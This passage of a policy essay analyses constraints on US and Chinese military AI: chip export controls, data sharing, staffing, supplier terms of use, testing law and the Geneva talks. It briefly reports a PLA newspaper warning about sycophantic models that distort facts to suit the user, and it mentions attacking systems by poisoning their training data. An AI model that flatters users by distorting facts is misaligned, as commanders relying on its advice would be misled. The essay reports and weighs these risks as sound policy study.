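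Corruption could make both buying and testing worse, since bribes can get a poor product past its testers. Li Shangfu ran the PLA's equipment department, which buys its weapons, before he became defence minister. The Communist Party expelled him in 2024 for taking and paying bribes. No public evidence appears to connect his case with AI.

A lack of skilled people may be a bigger problem for the PLA than for the Pentagon. Another CSET study of Chinese journal articles lists personnel who lack technical literacy and security clearances as one of three major obstacles, alongside data and chips. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants decision aids partly to make up for officers whose judgment it does not trust. An officer with poor judgment is less likely to notice bad advice from a machine. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026)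 reports that the PLA's newspaper warned in June 2026 of models that distort facts to suit the user. *China Bets Big on Military AI* (Bresnick) identifies centralised command as a further obstacle, since a faster recommendation saves little time if a distant superior has to approve it.

Some Chinese military writers see organisation as decisive, much as Horowitz and Ding do. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026), whose title means roughly "military rules before algorithms", argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when armies also changed their organisation, tactics and command.

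### Does the order of constraints differ?

Each side tends to think the other has fewer problems. Americans worried in 2020 about China's data and now worry about its speed. Most of the Chinese experts Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead, and several based this on reports of American tests. Each side mostly sees its rival's announcements and successful demonstrations, but it also sees its own missing files and late deliveries. Experts on both sides can also point to a strong rival to argue for more money.

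The sources add to the confusion because they are biased in opposite directions. Bresnick chose his 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, and he counted a recommendation to improve something as a sign that it was deficient. His study left out workforce problems and did not count how often each obstacle came up, so it can't rank them. Nearly all the articles also appeared before the American chip restrictions of October 2022. The procurement documents describe systems that buyers hope to get, and the Chinese military looks much more capable in the study based on them, which Bresnick also worked on.

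Computing power probably ranks higher among the PLA's constraints than among the Pentagon's. American units may have to wait for approved hardware, but their country has plenty of chips. Chinese developers copy other models' answers and shrink models, and military laboratories seek chips that American law forbids them to buy. They would have less reason to do this if chips were plentiful. Both countries have little data about the enemy's equipment and behaviour, and China has somewhat less.

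Institutions are harder to rank among these limits. Chinese complaints about standards, sharing and testing closely resemble American ones, and weak officers may make the problem worse. But the PLA does not publish when it ordered, approved and first used a system, so outsiders can't tell whether its procedures delay AI more than its lack of chips does.

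## Which policies would work under each answer?

Supplying an input helps only where it is scarce, while restricting one has the most effect where a shortage already limits the other side's military AI and no substitute is readily available. Both are governance levers, meaning policies that raise, limit or direct military AI through its inputs or its approval.

Limiting a plentiful input can also work if the limit is severe enough to make that input the scarcest, even after the target replaces what it can. In the earlier example, the invented force has 60 units of data, 100 of computing power and 80 of talent, so its output under the smallest-input rule is 60. If an opponent takes away 20 units of computing power, output stays at 60 because data is still the scarcest input. If the opponent takes away 60, output falls to 40. But if the force then replaces half of that loss with smuggled chips,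 home-made chips or more efficient software, it has 70 units of computing power and output returns to 60.

| Constraint | Policy | Who controls it | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in data centres | Export licences for chips | US Commerce Department | Foreign subsidiaries, rented chips, smuggling |
| On-board processors | Export bans on small chips | Exporting governments | Buying ordinary boards from resellers |
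| Data | Sharing agreements, transfer limits | The force that made the recordings | Own recordings, synthetic data, copying a partner's trained model |
| Skilled people | Pay, hiring rules, visas | Legislatures and personnel offices | Contractors, recruiting abroad |
| Pretrained models | Suppliers' terms of use | AI companies | Another supplier, open-weight models |
| Approval | Testing, legal review, budgets | Defence ministry and legislature | Waivers, money from outside the regular budget |

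### Chip export controls

The United States loosened its rules on selling AI chips to China in January 2026 and tightened them in November. Since 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had by default refused licences for high-end chips. It now decides case by case on chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026) lists conditions for a licence. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what goes to American customers, the recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment.

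Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a BIS statement that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". China is not allowed to use the chips for military purposes, according to NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. That condition is hard to enforce, because American officials can't easily see whether a chip in a Chinese data centre is being used for civilian or military work.

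A Chinese company doesn't need to import a chip if it can rent one in Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the November rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing limits by remote computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal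 risk" that buyers in those five countries will pass chips on.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so it counts for about 16,000 units, and the threshold equals

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000}=750$$

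By the estimates given earlier, 750 H100s would need about 15 months to train a large model, which is slow for a company competing at the frontier. But they could run a finished model at about 36 times the average load of the Pentagon's wartime agents. The rule therefore makes training and very large-scale use harder, but still allows a good deal of military use. The 16 H100s that the Chinese military laboratory wanted are less than a fortieth of the threshold, though other rules cover direct sales to such a buyer.

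The controls on AI chips cover almost no small processors. The Jetson TX2 that investigators found in a Russian Lancet counts for about 21 units on the same scale, far below the level at which those controls begin. Other American rules forbid selling such boards to Russia, but they are cheap, many civilian products use them, and a suitcase can hold enough for dozens of drones. An export ban on them may raise the price, as smuggling usually does, but it is unlikely to ground any drones.

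Larger users can also get around the rules. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS replied that it had required licences for such sales since 2023. The new rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting a training run between them. It could still stay under the threshold by running a finished model at several unconnected sites, since separate users don't need to share a machine.

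Finished models can also spread more easily than chips. The November rule formally cancels an American export control on certain models' weights, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. Anyone can download an open-weight model. Chip controls therefore act slowly on military AI. They can hold back the next generation of Chinese models, and through them the PLA, but they do little about models that already exist.

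### Agreements about data

Ukraine lets allies train models on its recordings without copying them, which gives it more control than handing over the files would. It can delay new data, withhold the most sensitive recordings or end a partner's access. But it can't take back what a model has already learned, and a developer could use that model to label other footage or to train a second model by distillation.

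The threat to cut off a partner's access to data is strongest when the data ages quickly, as jamming records do. With the six-month half-life assumed earlier, a partner would have half its useful data left six months after losing access. Ukraine's bargaining power therefore depends on continuing to record and label new data, and much of that power would disappear after a ceasefire.

Limits on sending data abroad, like chip controls, aim to deny rivals something they need to build AI. They would barely affect office chatbots but could matter for systems that interpret radar and sonar recordings. However, armed forces already keep most of these recordings secret, so a new ban on transfers would add little to existing rules against espionage.

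Sharing data within one country can increase the supply available to developers, and there is good evidence of a shortage at that level. The Pentagon is turning the core of its Advana platform into a War Data Platform that gives AI agents standard, secure access to data, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The law firm expects contractors to face pressure to open their interfaces, so that another company's product can connect without the original supplier's help. These changes would help developers reach existing files but wouldn't supply missing labels or recordings.

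Toh and Mullins want to go further and rebuild the government's own capacity to develop and oversee the data systems behind military AI. They accept that this would bring inefficiencies and upfront costs. It would also require many of the engineers and procurement staff whom the Pentagon has trouble keeping, so a staff shortage could hold back the policy before it reduced dependence on companies.

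### Hiring, pay and visas

If the military lacks people to buy and test AI, the most useful policy is to fill those posts and pay enough to keep people in them. The Pentagon can do most of this itself, though Congress sets the limits on pay. Paying more for AI researchers would help less as long as companies sell finished models.

Steckler argues for putting more technical people into fighting units. Army drone operators are enlisted soldiers who earn less than helicopter pilots and still do the menial jobs that go with their rank. He wants rank and pay to match the difficulty of the work, and training on the scale of the Army's aviation or intelligence training. Existing programmes fall well short. A general called the Army's scheme for bringing in civilian experts as officers a "disaster" in 2023, and officers in its AI scholars programme have fared worse in promotions than the Army as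 a whole. Hegseth has also ended Pentagon-funded study at many leading technical universities, which cuts the supply of technical people.

Immigration policy mainly affects the companies. A foreign researcher generally can't get an American security clearance before becoming a citizen, so a visa won't soon fill a tester's post on a classified programme. Visas may still add to the supply of people who build the models the Pentagon buys, and researchers who move to the United States aren't working in China. Steckler notes that researchers of Chinese origin increasingly choose to work in China and wants the American government to do more to attract and keep talent. If the shortage is of officials, however, immigration policy may help with the next decade's models but does little to shorten today's queue.

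Employees can also limit military AI by refusing to work on it. The 2018 protests at Google only moved Maven to Palantir. OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced resignations after signing Pentagon contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic had demanded, but the contracts stood. Refusal has a lasting effect only if no other qualified company wants the contract.

### Terms of use and "any lawful use"

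A supplier's terms of use, which set out what customers may do with a model, limit an armed force only as long as it can't replace that supplier quickly. Anthropic could limit Maven in this way for some months, while the Pentagon moved its classified work elsewhere.

Hegseth's January strategy is meant to stop AI suppliers from restricting lawful military uses of their products. He gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. A supplier that signs such a contract can no longer prohibit, for example, fully autonomous weapons if American law allows them. Under the strategy, officials should also prefer models whose usage policies don't restrict lawful military applications. The law firm Holland & Knight sees a conflict between the strategy and the safety rules that companies apply to other customers, and suggests that some companies may need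 a separate product for the Pentagon.

There is a good case against letting contracts set the rules of war. The companies are unelected, and Emil Michael's objection to one firm deciding military policy would apply just as much if the firm wanted fewer restrictions than the law imposes. Contract terms also bind only the parties, can change at the next negotiation, and are often secret. The supplier may be unable to see what users do on a classified network. If it discovers a violation, its main remedy is to withdraw, possibly in the middle of a war. Developers of open-weight models don't have that remedy.

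But an "any lawful use" clause restricts the military only as much as the law does. The Pentagon has never clearly defined the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its directive on autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum required an update of the directive by September 2026. Until Congress or the department writes a more exact rule, removing a company's restriction may leave no specific rule at all. Toh and Mullins share Michael's worry about private power but conclude that the government needs its own expertise and democratic control, which a contract clause doesn't provide.

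### Testing, legal review and the budget

Requiring approval before a system enters service is the most direct way to limit military AI, and it works even where data, chips and skilled people are plentiful. But the organisation that wants the system often controls the approval too, which weakens the requirement.

The latest attempt to write approval rules into American law is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the draft, this means operators must be able to supervise a machine, stop it and take manual control, and the machine must keep records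 of how it selected targets. The draft would also set testing criteria and create a register of failures and near misses. It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

The committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. Its text is less specific about surveillance of Americans than several rival proposals from Democratic senators, so it only partly covers one of the two assurances Anthropic wanted.

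The most important effect of such a law might be to stop Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board from waiving the review of autonomous weapons. The board can do so now because the review rests on a department directive, but the Senate draft would make it a statutory duty. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's had passed committee.

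A rule also needs people to apply it. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds, and a May 2025 memorandum had already ordered a staff cut of nearly 74 percent. If Congress adds the duty and accepts the budget cut, either systems will wait longer to be tested or the tests will become a formality.

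Congress can also slow or steer military AI through the budget. Lieutenant General Shanahan told Steckler that when he asked for flexible funds to start the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, House appropriators demanded a line-by-line account and he left feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes". The armed forces spent all of fiscal year 2025 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely repeats the previous budget and generally blocks new programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says this was the first time that had happened, and argues for steady yearly increases over "one-time infusions of cash". A one-time package is quicker, but it gives suppliers less reason to invest and the committee fewer chances to ask what the money bought.

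Oversight through the budget also requires information. Legislators who can't find out which systems failed a test will have trouble writing suitable funding conditions. In October 2025 Hegseth ordered his staff to send all communication with Congress through one office. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon.

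### When is delay worth it?

Steckler wants testing and oversight "modernized, not eliminated", partly because troops won't use a system they don't trust. Any months the Pentagon saves by skipping tests may therefore be lost once the system reaches the units. He cites the rushed M-16 rifle, which failed marines in Vietnam, and the Switchblade drones that Replicator bought quickly. Early tests had not prepared those drones for the jamming in Ukraine.

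He would match the testing to the system. For a cheap drone with a narrow task, trials by its users may be enough. For a complex autonomous aircraft, he wants specialists to attack it as an enemy would, by fooling its sensors or poisoning its training data. He also proposes better simulators, ranges where units can crash drones, and anonymous channels for reporting failures. These measures would require money and staff, but several would make testing both faster and stricter.

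Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree with the Pentagon that many barriers were overdue for removal, but argue that it has not built enough to replace them. It approved more suppliers for its classified networks without a matching increase in evaluators, trained staff or legal capacity. The presidential memorandum of 5 June names assurance, meaning that AI is reliable and follows the law, as one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry say the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it, yet requires new models to be in use within a month. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects.

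Part of their technical evidence is weaker. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Models have changed since then, and answering trivia from memory is unlike summarising records that Maven has just supplied, so these figures don't measure how often a targeting assistant is wrong. They do show that error rates vary a great deal by task, which is a reason to test an assistant on the task it will do.

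Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue more broadly that military AI should meet the same thresholds as other safety-critical systems. During the Cold War, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr helped found the practice of setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk. He proposed an upper bound of 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power, and held that engineers should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of making that decision themselves, using a race with China as the excuse. They think unreliable AI could leave American forces worse off against China.

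They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This goes a bit too far for war. A commander choosing between a flawed detector and an exhausted analyst needs to know which misses more, and a fixed threshold can't show that. But comparing averages would also mislead if the detector made all its mistakes on the same foggy night.

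The Pentagon replies that moving slowly is the greater risk. In its strategy, it declares that "speed wins", calls for a "wartime approach" to obstacles, and requires monthly reports on how fast its priority projects deploy. The reasoning is that a force that fields a system early learns from its users within days, while waiting gives a rival time to learn. Delay has killed people, as when armoured vehicles reached Iraq years late. Steckler concedes that for a nation fighting for its survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. A Ukrainian soldier told him that his unit doesn't worry about bad equipment because it simply stops using anything that goes bad.

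Much of the disagreement comes down to a few quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that a new system has a serious hidden flaw, $L$ the loss if it does and troops use it, $c$ the cost of a month's delay, and $k$ the rate at which testing finds flaws. The total expected cost after $t$ months of testing is

$$ct+pLe^{-kt}$$

which is lowest at

$$t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{kpL}{c}$$

or at zero if $kpL$ is less than $c$. In the invented cases below, $p$ is 40 percent and a month of ordinary testing halves the chance that a flaw remains.

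| Case | Loss from a flaw | Cost of a month's delay | Best testing time (months) | Chance of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drone | 2 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Targeting system | 50 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.9% |
| Same, testing twice as fast | 50 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.4% |
| Same system in a major war | 50 | 5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| In a major war, testing twice as fast | 50 | 5 | 1.2 | 7.2% |

The soldier is right about his drone, but his reasoning doesn't apply to software that chooses targets for a whole campaign. War shortens the best testing time, but not to zero. Faster testing reduces both the delay and the remaining risk, which supports Steckler's plan to expand testing capacity and counts against cutting the testing office. The Pentagon could defend its position by showing that $c$ is very high even in peacetime, but the strategy's slogan doesn't show that. The formula also doesn't specify whose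 losses belong in $L$. The harm to civilians from a wrong strike may not appear in any programme's accounts, which is why Starr would leave the threshold to society.

### The talks in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty, or even an agreement to negotiate one. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. At its review conference in November 2026, diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). JURIST attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition (*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument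 on autonomous weapons*). Because the convention decides by consensus, that majority can't overrule two major military powers.

Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in 2025 that global efforts on military AI, including those at the United Nations, lacked specifics and had not settled how much risk is acceptable.

The main proposals in Geneva concern how weapons are used, and none would limit the supply of chips, recordings or engineers. A ban would cover a type of weapon, while the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) asks states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The Senate's draft also mostly regulates use and approval, although its register of failures would give testers new data. Of the current measures described here, the American chip rule most directly targets an input to military AI, and Washington imposed it without a treaty.

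Rules about use target the harm itself, so they don't hinder a mine-hunting drone or an office chatbot, but they are difficult to verify. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that no inspector can see from outside. Inspectors can count large data centres much more easily. But small drones hardly depend on data centres, so a treaty limiting data centres would barely affect many of the weapons discussed in the Geneva talks.
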